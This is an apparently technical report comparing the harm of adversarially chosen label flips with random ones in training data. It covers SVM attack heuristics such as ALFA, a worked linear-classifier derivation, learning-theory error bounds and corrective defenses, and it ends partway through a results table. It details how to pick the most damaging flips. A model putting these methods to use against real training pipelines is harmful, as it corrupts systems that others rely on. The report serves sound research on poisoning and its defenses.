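# How much more damage chosen label flips do than random ones

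## What is compared and how the gap is measured

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. In supervised learning, a program uses training examples to fit a classifier that predicts the labels of new examples. Each training example has features (the words of an email, the pixels of an image) and a label (spam or legitimate, a 1 or a 7). A label flip changes the label to a wrong one and leaves the features unchanged. Tired or careless annotators also produce wrong labels, which researchers have long studied as random noise. An attacker, however, can choose which labels to flip. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a user of a shared spam filter, who controls the labels on her own messages and can decide which of them to mislabel. The gap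 measured here is how much more harm chosen flips do than the same number of random ones.

In a hypothetical case, a training set has 1,000 examples split evenly between two classes, and a classifier trained on the correct labels has a test error of 5%. An attacker has a budget of 100 label flips. Flipping 100 labels uniformly at random raises test error to 6% on average over many draws, while flipping 100 labels chosen by an attack procedure raises it to 20%. The damage gap is the test error after chosen flips minus the average test error after random flips at the same budget, which here is 14 percentage points. The budget ratio is the number of random flips needed to reach a given test error divided by the number of chosen flips needed to reach it. If it takes 400 random flips to reach 20% error, the budget ratio at that error is 4.

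| Labels flipped, of 1,000 (invented) | Test error, random flips | Test error, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 6% | 20% |
| 200 | 8% | 40% |
| 400 | 20% | 50% |
| 450 | 40% | 50% |
| 500 | 50% | 50% |

If the two columns are plotted as curves, the damage gap is the vertical distance between them and the budget ratio measures the horizontal distance. The two measures can move in opposite directions. At 20 flips the gap is only 3 points, but random flips need 200 labels to match the 8% error, a ratio of 10. At 200 flips the gap is 32 points and the ratio is only 2.25, because the random curve climbs steeply once nearly half the labels are wrong. A paper that reports one measure at one budget can therefore make the same attack look minor or enormous. The ratio is also less reliable at small budgets, where the random curve is almost flat and mismeasuring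 test error by one point can shift the equivalent number of random flips by a hundred.

### Why 50% is the reference

On a test set split equally between two classes, random guessing gives 50% error, so a classifier with that error rate does no better than chance. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), compare their results with this baseline and point out that a classifier with a higher error rate has predictive power again. For example, a classifier that errs on 60% of cases would err on only 40% if its answers were reversed. The baseline depends on the number of classes and how common each one is. If 90% of test examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class has only 10% error, so a model with 10% error may be unable to tell the classes apart at all. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives 90%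 error.

The line at 50% also limits the budget ratio. When half the labels in a balanced two-class training set are wrong at random, the labels carry no information about the features, and average test error should be near 50%. If chosen flips reach 50% error with 10% of the labels, the ratio at that point cannot be much above 5.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert trained support vector machines, a kind of classifier described below, on 200 examples and measured what share of the labels random flipping and their ALFA attack each had to flip before test error reached 50%. For a linear machine on the acoustic dataset, random flipping needed 41.5% and ALFA needed 17.3%, a ratio of 2.4 against a ceiling of about 2.9. On the dna dataset, ALFA needed more flips than random flipping did, 44.2% against 42.5%, so the ratio was slightly below 1.

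### The attacker's problem has two levels

A result below 1 looks paradoxical, since an attacker could always copy the random flips. It arises because no practical attack finds the best flips. The attacker faces an optimization problem with another optimization problem inside it. Let $y_i$ be the correct label of training example $x_i$, coded as $-1$ or $+1$, let $z_i$ be the label the attacker leaves in its place, and let $L$ be the flip budget:

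$$\max_{z}\ \mathrm{Error}_{\text{clean}}(f_z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[z_i\neq y_i]\le L,$$

$$\text{where}\quad f_z=\arg\min_{f}\Big[\Omega(f)+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),z_i\big)\Big].$$

The outer level, in the first line, picks at most $L$ labels to flip to maximize error on clean data. The inner level, in the second, is ordinary training. It treats the labels $z$ as true and returns the victim model $f_z$, which minimizes the sum of a complexity penalty $\Omega$ and a loss $\ell$ for each example the model fits badly. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two. Each candidate set of flips has its own victim model, so the attacker can find out how much damage a set does only by training on it or estimating the outcome of training. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) treats this two-level problem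 as the general form of data poisoning and most other attack methods as shortcuts to it.

Papers define the limit on flips differently. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) requires exactly $p$ flips instead of at most $L$. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert allow each label's flip to count by a different amount toward the limit, then set every amount to 1. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) concerns an attacker who intercepts data during training and may flip a fixed fraction of the labels under its control in each round to maximize clean validation loss after the last round. A per-round limit is hard to compare with a limit on a fixed training set because the same example can have a wrong label in one round and the right one in the next.

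Finding the most damaging set of flips by exhaustive search is infeasible even on tiny datasets. There are more than $7\times10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to check them all on a 12-core workstation and stopped the program after a month. At a million trained models per second, the search would take over $10^{17}$ years. An efficient exact method is also unlikely, because Xiao, Biggio and colleagues class the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

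Attackers in the literature use heuristics, such as a greedy search that tries each flip individually, keeps the most harmful one, and repeats. For 20 flips among 300 examples, this takes 300 + 299 + … + 281 = 5,810 training runs, which is feasible for a small linear model. Paudice and colleagues call their own greedy solution "(possibly) suboptimal", because the best pair of flips may not include the best single flip.

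The measured damage gap is a lower bound on the true one, because the heuristic's set of flips is only one of those the budget allows, and the best set does at least as much harm. A small gap may therefore reflect a weak attack as easily as a robust model. The bound assumes a sound evaluation, which some work on graph data lacked. The choice of objective can also weaken an attack. Most procedures maximize a smooth loss on clean data because an error count gives an optimizer no gradient to follow, but the flips that raise the loss most are not always the ones that cause the most errors. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no set of flips within the budget can change a given prediction.

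In exceptional cases, sorting the labels is enough to find the most damaging flips. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers a single prediction in which each flip reduces the winning class's lead by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips. The attacker can then rank the labels by that amount and flip from the top until the lead is gone, and a proof of a few lines shows that no smaller set suffices. Overall test error generally can't be split into fixed amounts per flip, because each flip changes the model and therefore the effect of the next flip.

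### Linear classifiers, support vector machines and kernels

The output of the inner level depends on the kind of model. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, computes a score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more.

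Training uses a loss that grows as a prediction gets worse. The product $yf(x)$ is positive when the prediction agrees with the label, and large when it agrees by a wide margin. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-yf(x))$, is zero when the product is at least 1 and rises in a straight line as the product falls below 1. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, has a similar shape but never reaches zero. If an example has a product of 3, its hinge loss is 0 and its logistic loss is about 0.05. Flipping its label without changing the model makes the product $-3$, which raises the hinge loss to 4 and the logistic loss to about 3.05. Retraining then moves the boundary to reduce such losses.

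A support vector machine (SVM) combines the hinge loss with a preference for a wide margin, the band around the decision boundary in which scores lie between $-1$ and $1$. It minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\big).$$

A smaller $\|w\|$ means a wider band, and $C$ sets the penalty for each violation, meaning an example inside the band or on the wrong side. The margin is "soft" because it allows violations. A small $C$ permits many of them in exchange for a wide margin, while a large $C$ pushes the machine toward fitting every label, including the wrong ones.

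The same solution has a second form, which says more about single labels:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i y_i\,k(x_i,x)+b,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

Each training example pulls the classifier's prediction toward its own label with weight $\alpha_i$. Examples on the correct side and outside the margin have weight zero, so deleting them would not change the classifier. The others, which lie on the margin or violate it, are the support vectors. No weight can exceed $C$, so $C$ also limits the influence of any one flipped label. An example with weight zero can gain weight once its label is wrong, so the labels worth attacking are not limited to those of the current support vectors.

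The function $k$ is a kernel, a measure of similarity between two examples. If it is the plain inner product $x_i^\top x$, the boundary is flat. The RBF kernel, $k(x_i,x)=e^{-\gamma\|x_i-x\|^2}$, falls from 1 toward 0 as two examples move apart, so each support vector mainly affects its own neighbourhood and the boundary can curve. A larger $\gamma$ makes the neighbourhood smaller. (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert use the same letters differently: their $\gamma$ is the price of violations and their $C$ the flip budget.)

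For linear models and SVMs with these losses, the inner problem is convex, so an attacker can solve it reliably. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because training stops at one of many solutions, and the same flips can do different damage from one run to the next.

### What makes a comparison fair

The damage gap subtracts the average damage from random flips, so the random flips need to be repeated many times. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert averaged over 60 repetitions. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) used one fixed random seed. In its results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes, a linear SVM lost 6.6 points of accuracy with 10% of labels flipped at random and 6.0 points with 20%. Twice as many wrong labels should not make a classifier better, so the reversal is probably due to chance, and any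 gap measured against a single such run would include that error.

In their experiments on synthetic data, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues instead used the most harmful of 10 random draws as the baseline. Choosing that draw is already a crude attack, since it requires training ten models and comparing them. If error rates are normally distributed, the worst of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the gap measured from this baseline is smaller than it would be under the definition used here.

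With more than two classes, random flipping also needs a rule for picking the new label. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) defines random flipping as changing the labels of a fraction of training points, using a set of probabilities for the new label that may depend on the true one. Khan and Abusaqer drew a wrong label at random. With ten classes, an attacker chooses which examples to flip and which of nine wrong labels to give each one, so the gap between chosen and random flips combines the effects of both choices. An experimenter can separate these effects by adding a third condition in which the examples are drawn at random and the attack chooses the wrong labels.

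The measured gap also depends on which data the attacker uses to evaluate the flips. Paudice and colleagues use a validation set, separate from both the training data and the test data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues measure the loss on the training examples with their original labels. If an attacker instead tunes the flips on the test set used to report the error, part of the damage is specific to that set and would shrink on fresh data. Random flips are not tuned this way, so the measured gap is too large. All three SVM and linear-classifier papers give the attacker full knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm. An attacker without this knowledge must choose flips using a stand-in model, and their effect may not carry over to the real one.

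Studies also differ in how they choose the victim's settings. A defender who retrains on bad data may choose a new $C$, the weight an SVM gives to margin violations, and the right value varies widely. In the experiments of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, cross-validation (repeated training on one part of the data and testing on the rest) gave 0.0078 for a linear SVM on the dna dataset and 64 for an RBF SVM on ijcnn1. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert kept $C$ at 1 throughout. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues argue from experiments on logistic regression that constant settings make models look more fragile than they are. In their broader study, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), they let the defender retune on a small trusted set. The penalty on complexity then rose with the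 number of poisoned points and reduced the attack's effect.

Those attacks altered features as well as labels, so the size of the effect may differ for label flips, though the direction is plausibly the same. Retuning on the flipped data is a weaker remedy, because the wrong labels then influence which settings are picked. The experimenter has to use the same rule for random and chosen flips.

Flipping labels in only one class is a different attack from flipping them in both. Suppose 100 flips in the invented training set above all move members of one class into the other. The classes go from 500 and 500 to 400 and 600, and the model may start to favor the larger class even if the attacker made no effort to find the most damaging flips. Random flips over the whole set leave the proportions about equal. A baseline for a one-class attack should therefore draw its random flips from the same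 class. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a one-class attack that relabels a fraction of malicious table rows as benign, and it measures the damage by accuracy on clean test data.

An attack on a single class can leave overall accuracy unchanged. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 labels from truck to car (0.5% of the training set) led the model to classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points, unless errors in other classes also rose. The damage gap between these flips and random ones would be close to zero if measured by total test error.

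## A worked example: why chosen flips do more than random ones

A simple linear classifier shows why the choice of flips matters. Its score is $w^\top x$, where the weight vector $w$ is the average of the training examples' feature vectors, each multiplied by its label. The calculation below is original to this report.

Let $s=yx$ be an example's features times its correct label. This reflects the negative class through the origin, so the two classes form a single cloud of points. Assume that the cloud is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and a variance of 1 in every direction. The length $|\mu|$, called the separation here, is half the distance between the class centers, in standard deviations. The classifier is right about an example when $w^\top s$ is positive. Since $w^\top s$ is normal with mean $w^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $|w|$, the test error is

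$$\mathrm{Error}(w)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu}{|w|}\right)=\Phi(-|\mu|\cos\theta),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\mu$. Only the direction of $w$ affects the error. With correct labels and unlimited data, $w$ equals $\mu$, and the error is 15.9% at a separation of 1 and 2.3% at a separation of 2.

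### Random flips shorten the average, chosen flips turn it

If a random fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, a share $1-\eta$ of the examples contributes $s$ to the average and the rest contribute $-s$. The result is $w=(1-\eta)\mu-\eta\mu=(1-2\eta)\mu$, which is shorter than $\mu$ but points the same way, so with unlimited data the error doesn't change. Even with 49% of the labels wrong, the classifier makes exactly the same predictions, although $w$ is a fiftieth of its original length.

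An attacker can instead pick a direction, given by a vector $u$ of length 1, and flip the fraction $\eta$ of examples that lie farthest along it. The cut-off is $q=\Phi^{-1}(1-\eta)$ standard deviations above the mean. If $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the flipped examples lie on average $\varphi(q)/\eta$ farther along $u$ than the cloud as a whole, which is about 1.75 standard deviations when $\eta=0.1$. Each flip turns a contribution of $s$ into $-s$, so the average loses twice what the flipped examples had contributed:

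$$w=\mu-2\big(\eta\mu+\varphi(q)u\big)=(1-2\eta)\mu-2\varphi(q)u.$$

The first term is the same as under random flips. The second comes from the attacker's choice and pushes $w$ away from $u$.

No other set of flips of the same size pushes $w$ farther in that direction, because the attacker has already taken the examples with the largest values along $u$. All the weight vectors that the attacker can reach therefore lie in a ball of radius $2\varphi(q)$ around the point $(1-2\eta)\mu$. The largest angle between $\mu$ and a vector in that ball belongs to a line from the origin that just touches the ball, which gives

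$$\sin\theta_{\max}=\frac{2\varphi(q)}{(1-2\eta)|\mu|}.$$

The attack is exact for this classifier, so the damage gap is the true gap, not just a lower bound. The best $u$ leans partly toward $\mu$, so the attacker flips examples that are far out on the correct side of the boundary and also off to one side.

In two dimensions, with $\mu=(1,0)$ and 10% of labels flipped, $2\varphi(q)$ is 0.351 and the sine is $0.351/0.8=0.439$. The best direction is $u=(0.44,\,0.90)$, and the weight vector becomes $(0.65,\,-0.32)$, 26 degrees from $\mu$. The error rises to 18.4%. With 20% of labels flipped, the angle is 69 degrees and the error is 36.0%.

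If the attacker can flip enough labels, the ball includes the origin and the attacker can make $w$ point in any direction. Flipping the examples farthest out along $\mu$ then reverses the classifier. This takes flipping more than about 21% of the labels at a separation of 1 and more than about 32% at a separation of 2.

| Labels flipped | Separation 1, random | Separation 1, chosen | Separation 2, random | Separation 2, chosen |
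|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9% | 18.4% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 36.0% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 15.9% | 84.1% (reversed) | 2.3% | 16.1% |

At a separation of 1, doubling the budget from 10% to 20% raises the damage gap from 2.5 points to 20. The error depends on the cosine of the angle, which hardly changes while the angle is small, so the first few flips do little, and flipping 1% of the labels adds only about 0.04 points. When the classes are farther apart, it also takes more flips to do the same damage, because a longer $\mu$ is harder to turn.

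Random flips have no effect until half the labels are wrong, when $w$ becomes zero and the classifier does no better than chance. It therefore takes 50% random flips to match the damage from 10% chosen ones, a budget ratio of 5, even though the damage is only 2.5 points.

### Features per training example

Real training sets are finite, and this makes random flips harmful too. The average over $n$ examples differs from its expected value by a sampling error. With $d$ features, each coordinate of $w$ has a variance of about $1/n$, so the squared length of the sampling error is about $d/n$. Nearly all of it is at right angles to $\mu$ when there are many features. Under random flips the useful part of $w$ shrinks while the sampling error keeps its size:

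$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{(1-2\eta)|\mu|}{\sqrt{(1-2\eta)^2|\mu|^2+d/n}}.$$

Dividing top and bottom by $1-2\eta$ shows that random flips have the same effect as cutting the training set to $(1-2\eta)^2n$ correctly labeled examples. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises the error as much as throwing away 64% of the examples, and flipping 40% raises it as much as throwing away 96%. With a separation of 1, 300 features and 400 examples ($d/n=0.75$), the error is about 22% with correct labels, 28% with 20% random flips and 41% with 40%.

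Chosen flips exploit the same weakness. Suppose the attacker flips the examples farthest out along $\mu$. With unlimited data and a budget too small to reverse the classifier, this would only shorten $w$ and do no harm. With 300 features and 400 examples, it leaves the sampling error about as large as before but cuts the useful part of $w$ from $(1-2\eta)|\mu|$ to $(1-2\eta)|\mu|-2\varphi(q)$. At a 10% budget, the useful part falls to 0.45, compared with 0.80 under random flips, and the classifier's error rate is 32% instead of 25%. At 20%, the useful part is almost zero, and the error rate is 48% instead of 28%. An attacker who also took into account the sampling error of the particular training set could do somewhat more damage.

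At the 10% budget, the damage gap is about 7 points, compared with 2.5 for unlimited data. But the budget ratio falls from 5 to about 2.8, because random flips now reach 32% error with 27.5% of the labels. As the number of features per example grows, the damage gap eventually shrinks, because the classifier learns little even from correct labels. With 20 features per example, it has 41% error before any flips, and the same 10% attack opens a gap of only 3 points.

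Intuitions from the unlimited-data case can therefore be wrong. El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* for random flips whose rate may differ between the two classes. They analyzed a linear classifier on data drawn from a mixture of normal distributions, with the numbers of features and examples growing together. The classifier that was optimal with few features failed badly in this setting.

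### What the model leaves out

The model's most important simplification is the averaging classifier. The model also has two equally common, equally round classes and a flat boundary with no constant term, so an attacker cannot shift the boundary without turning it. The attacker knows $\mu$, and the defender neither inspects the labels nor tunes any settings.

Averaging is a known method that tolerates random flips especially well. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) derives it from the hinge loss by removing the floor at zero, which leaves the "unhinged" loss $1-yf(x)$. Minimizing this loss with a penalty on $|w|^2$ gives a $w$ proportional to the average of label times features. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the expected loss on an example becomes $1-(1-2\eta)yf(x)$. The flips shrink the term that depends on the classifier but do not change the best direction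 for $w$.

Standard losses have no such guarantee. The same paper cites a 2010 result by Long and Servedio about convex potentials, a family that includes the logistic loss. They constructed a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which minimizing any of these losses does no better than guessing if labels are randomly flipped at any nonzero rate. The dataset is contrived, but it shows that the flat random-flip columns in the table result from averaging and that linear classifiers in general don't share this robustness. An attacker would gain little from choosing the flips on such data, unless they reversed the classifier's predictions.

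Averaging is also unusually sensitive to extreme examples. Flipping one label moves $w$ by $2s/n$, which grows without limit as the example lies farther out. An SVM caps the weight of each example at $C$, so the distant flips that do the most harm here may not do the most harm to an SVM.

### Error floors in learning theory

Learning theorists have studied the same contrast without assuming a particular classifier or distribution. They ask what error a learner can guarantee in the worst case, usually in Valiant's framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. There, a correct rule from a known class determines every label, and the learner must find a nearly correct rule with high probability. The results depend on how the wrong examples are chosen and which parts of them can be wrong.

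Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied labels that are each wrong independently with probability $\eta$. A candidate rule with true error $e$ disagrees with such a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. The disagreement rate is

$$e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta=\eta+e(1-2\eta).$$

The correct rule disagrees at rate $\eta$, and any rule with an error of at least $\varepsilon$ disagrees at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$ more often. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, enough examples will reveal the difference. For $N$ candidate rules and a failure probability of $\delta$, it suffices to take

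$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples and pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. The factor $(1-2\eta)^2$ is the same one that reduced the effective sample size in the worked example. Random flips raise the cost of learning but put no floor under the error. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an infeasible amount of computing, however, as Angluin and Laird also prove.

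In Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, each example still has an independent probability $\eta$ of being corrupt, but an adversary may replace both the features and the label of a corrupt example. Their proof uses two rules that disagree on two rare points, A and B. One rule labels A positive and B negative, and the other does the reverse. The adversary uses the corrupt examples to show each point with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one. The training data then look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner has to guess. The adversary can do this whenever $\eta$ is at least $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learner's target error, so no learner can guarantee an error below $\eta/(1-\eta)$. With 10% corrupt examples, this bound is 11.1%.

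*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) studies an adversary that sees the whole sample before picking which examples to replace. This raises the floor to $2\eta$. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) notes that the floor is still $2\eta$ under "nasty classification noise", where the adversary picks the examples but can change only their labels. This is the closest match in this theory to chosen label flips.

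Blanc retells the argument for $2\eta$. Suppose that two rules differ on a single point, which makes up a fraction $2\eta$ of the data. The adversary flips half of that point's labels, which is a fraction $\eta$ of all the labels. The point's labels are now evenly split whichever rule is true, so a classifier that always gives the same answer there risks an error of $2\eta$. A classifier that tosses a coin on that point is wrong there half the time, for a total error of $\eta$. Blanc proves that randomized predictions can achieve an error close to $\eta$ in general. Non-random classifiers can do about as well if no single point makes up a noticeable share of the data.

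| Who picks the wrong examples | What may be wrong | Floor for a non-random classifier | Floor at $\eta=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Label | None, for $\eta$ below 50% | 0% |
| Chance | Features and label, set by an adversary | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 11.1% |
| Adversary | Features and label | $2\eta$ | 20% |
| Adversary | Label | $2\eta$ | 20% |

In the introduction to their 2015 paper on support vector machines, Xiao and colleagues cite lower bounds on error of $\eta/(1-\eta)$ for stochastic label noise and $2\eta$ for adversarial label noise. The second is essentially right, although the paper they cite for it also gives the adversary control over features. The first is wrong for ordinary two-class training. It comes from Kearns and Li, who prove it for an adversary who rewrites whole examples and contrast it with the much higher rates of random label noise that learners can withstand.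 They prove the same bound for random label noise only in the special case where the learner sees examples of one class. The mistake understates the difference between random and chosen flips, because at 10% flips it gives lower bounds of 11% and 20% when the correct ones are 0% and 20%.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt (nasty noise) with one who corrupts a random selection (malicious noise). Both control the content of the corrupted examples. For efficient learners that must work on any distribution, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. If the distribution is fixed, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are learning problems in which an efficient learner withstands malicious noise at some rate, while nasty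 noise at a thousandth of that rate keeps every efficient learner below 51% accuracy.

When there are two classes and an adversary can change only labels, nearly all he can do is choose which examples to flip. If the examples were picked at random, he could only choose whether to flip each one's label. The correct label would then remain the more common one at every point in feature space, and a learner with enough data could still find the right rule.

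The theory also gives an upper bound on the harm chosen flips can do to an ideal victim. Suppose the best available rule has an error of $e_0$ on clean data, and the victim model has the fewest disagreements with the training labels after a fraction $\eta$ of them is flipped. The best rule disagrees with at most $e_0+\eta$ of these labels, so the victim does too. Restoring the correct labels can add at most another $\eta$, so with plenty of data the victim's test error is at most $e_0+2\eta$. With a separation of 1 and 22% chosen flips, this bound is $15.9+44=59.9$%, but the averaging classifier is already reversed and has 84.1% error. Part of the damage therefore comes from how that classifier learns, not from lost information. SVMs and logistic regression also lack this guarantee, because they minimize a smoother substitute for the number of disagreements.

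### When enough features cancel the attacker's advantage

A classifier with far more features than training examples can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict well. *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2020) proves this for the maximum-margin classifier, an SVM that allows no margin violations. The result covers labels that an adversary has flipped.

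They assume two classes with centers at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same spread around each, built from independent components without heavy tails. The adversary may change the labels in any part of feature space that has a total probability of at most $\eta$. For a failure probability of $\delta$ and a large constant $C$ that they do not specify, the main conditions are

$$d\ge C\max\!\big(|\mu|^2n,\;n^2\ln(n/\delta)\big),\qquad |\mu|^2\ge C\ln(n/\delta),\qquad \eta\le 1/C.$$

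The error on correctly labeled test data is then at most $e^{-c|\mu|^4/d}$ for another constant $c$. If $|\mu|^4$ grows faster than $d$, this error goes to zero whichever labels the adversary flips within the allowed fraction, so the gap in damage between chosen and random flips disappears.

The proof tracks $w$ through gradient descent, which improves it in small steps and gradually approaches the maximum-margin direction on such data. At each step, every example pulls $w$ toward its own label with a strength proportional to its current loss. Mislabeled examples could therefore dominate training if their losses stayed high while the others fell. Having enough features prevents this because the examples are then almost at right angles to one another, so fitting one barely affects the others. All the losses fall at similar rates, and none exceeds another by more than a constant factor. Since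 wrong labels are a small minority, their combined pull stays small, and each step still moves $w$ toward $\mu$. The classifier fits the wrong labels mostly through irrelevant features, which does little harm on new examples.

Formally, this adversary chooses a region of feature space without seeing the training sample, so he is weaker than an attacker who picks individual labels. The central steps of the proof depend only on how many labels in the sample are wrong, so the result seems to extend to an attacker who has seen the sample, though Chatterji and Long do not claim this.

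The theorem's conditions are far from those of the worked example. With 100 training examples, $\delta=0.01$ and $C=1$, the theorem requires about 92,000 features, and the proof actually assumes a large $C$. For the error bound to be useful, $|\mu|^4$ must exceed the number of features, so the separation must be more than 17. Classes that far apart hardly overlap, and the only difficulty is finding the right direction from 100 examples.

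A separation of this size protects even the averaging classifier. By the formulas above, after an attacker flips the 10% of examples farthest out along $\mu$, the classifier's weight vector is about 66 degrees from $\mu$. Because $17\cos 66^\circ$ is almost 7, the classifier still misclassifies far fewer than one example in a million. Chatterji and Long describe the same effect with a vote among 100 independent experts who are each right three quarters of the time. The majority is still right more than 95% of the time after someone reverses 25 of the votes. The protection therefore depends on having many features that each carry some information about the class, not just on having many features. Adding only irrelevant features makes the bound worse and eventually makes learning impossible, even with correct labels.

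The paper's simulations flipped labels only at random, so they do not test the claim about adversaries. Chatterji and Long trained on 100 examples with up to 3,000 features and flipped 5% or 10% of the labels. In one series, with 50 informative features, the test error first fell as they added irrelevant features and then slowly rose. The maximum of 3,000 features is also below the $n^2=10{,}000$ that the theorem would require even with its constant and logarithm left out.

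## The first direct comparisons, on support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert a support vector machine (SVM). They used a heuristic to choose which labels to flip. The attack worked even though an SVM caps each example's weight at $C$, which might have protected it from the distant flips that do the most harm to the averaging classifier.

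### Confident examples and a random direction

The heuristic first trains an SVM on the correct labels. It then preferentially flips the labels of examples that this SVM classifies confidently. A wrong label is likely to turn such an example into a support vector, so the retrained boundary moves toward it.

Confident flips scattered around the data would partly cancel each other out, so the heuristic also draws a random hyperplane through feature space. It gives priority to flipping positive examples on the hyperplane's positive side and negative examples on its negative side. These flips all push the boundary to rotate the same way.

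Xiao, Biggio and colleagues put both preferences into one score when they revised the attack in 2015:

$$v_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{C}-\beta_1s_i-\beta_2q_i.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the example's weight in the SVM trained on correct labels, and $s_i$ is that SVM's score $f(x_i)$ times the label $y_i$, so $s_i$ is large for confident, correct classifications. The term $q_i$ is the same quantity for the random hyperplane. The attack scales $s$ and $q$ so that the largest value of each is 1, and flips the labels with the lowest $v_i$ until the budget runs out.

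Both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are 0.1, so the first term dominates. An example outside the margin with $s=0.8$ and $q=0.5$ has a score of $-0.13$. A support vector with half the maximum weight, $s=0.2$, and $q=1$ has a score of 0.38. The attack therefore flips the labels of nearly all the confident examples before it flips the label of a heavily weighted support vector.

For a linear machine with no constant term, the heuristic chooses among confident examples in the same way as the worked example. It flips those that lie farthest along a direction that combines the classifier's own direction with a sideways one. The worked example computed the best sideways direction, while the heuristic draws it at random, so it tries many hyperplanes and trains an SVM on each resulting set of flips. In the original version, as Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe it, the heuristic then keeps the set with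 the highest test error. Measuring the final damage on the same test examples would overstate it.

### A correction built for random flips

The 2011 paper also proposes a defense, which changes the matrix that an SVM uses in training. To find its weights, an SVM minimizes

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_jQ_{ij}-\sum_i\alpha_i,\qquad Q_{ij}=y_iy_j\,k(x_i,x_j),$$

with each weight between 0 and $C$ and the same total weight in both classes. The labels enter $Q$ in pairs, as the product $y_iy_j$. Suppose that each label flips independently with probability $\eta$. The product keeps its sign if both labels flip or neither does, and changes sign if exactly one flips. On average this multiplies it by

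$$(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2-2\eta(1-\eta)=(1-2\eta)^2.$$

The diagonal entries stay the same, because $y_i^2=1$ whichever label is right. The corrected machine uses these expected values in place of $Q$. If the defender assumes that 10% of the labels are wrong, the off-diagonal entries shrink to 64% of their original size, and at 20% they shrink to 36%.

A relatively larger diagonal penalizes putting a lot of weight on a single example, so the SVM spreads its weight over more of them. At the extreme of $\eta=50\%$, the off-diagonal entries vanish. With an RBF kernel and equally large classes, every example then gets the same weight, and the SVM becomes the averaging classifier from the worked example, applied in the kernel's feature space. The correction thus moves the SVM toward a classifier that tolerates random flips unusually well but that coordinated flips can still turn.

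Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted their attack, ALFA, to the corrected machine in 2012. They found that the machine was resilient to random flips but that ALFA still damaged it badly, though they give no numbers.

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) reports numerical results from a later test comparing the corrected machine with a plain SVM, both with RBF kernels, averaged over five runs. One dataset, Moon, is synthetic and has two features. The other contains handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images.

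They used two attacks on Moon. One was alfa-tilt, the 2015 revision of the Biggio heuristic, and the other flipped labels far from the boundary of a linear classifier. On the digits, they flipped the labels of support vectors chosen at random from those with the largest weights.

| Labels flipped | Moon, alfa-tilt: plain SVM | Moon, alfa-tilt: corrected | Moon, distant flips: plain SVM | Moon, distant flips: corrected | Digits: plain SVM | Digits: corrected |
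|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
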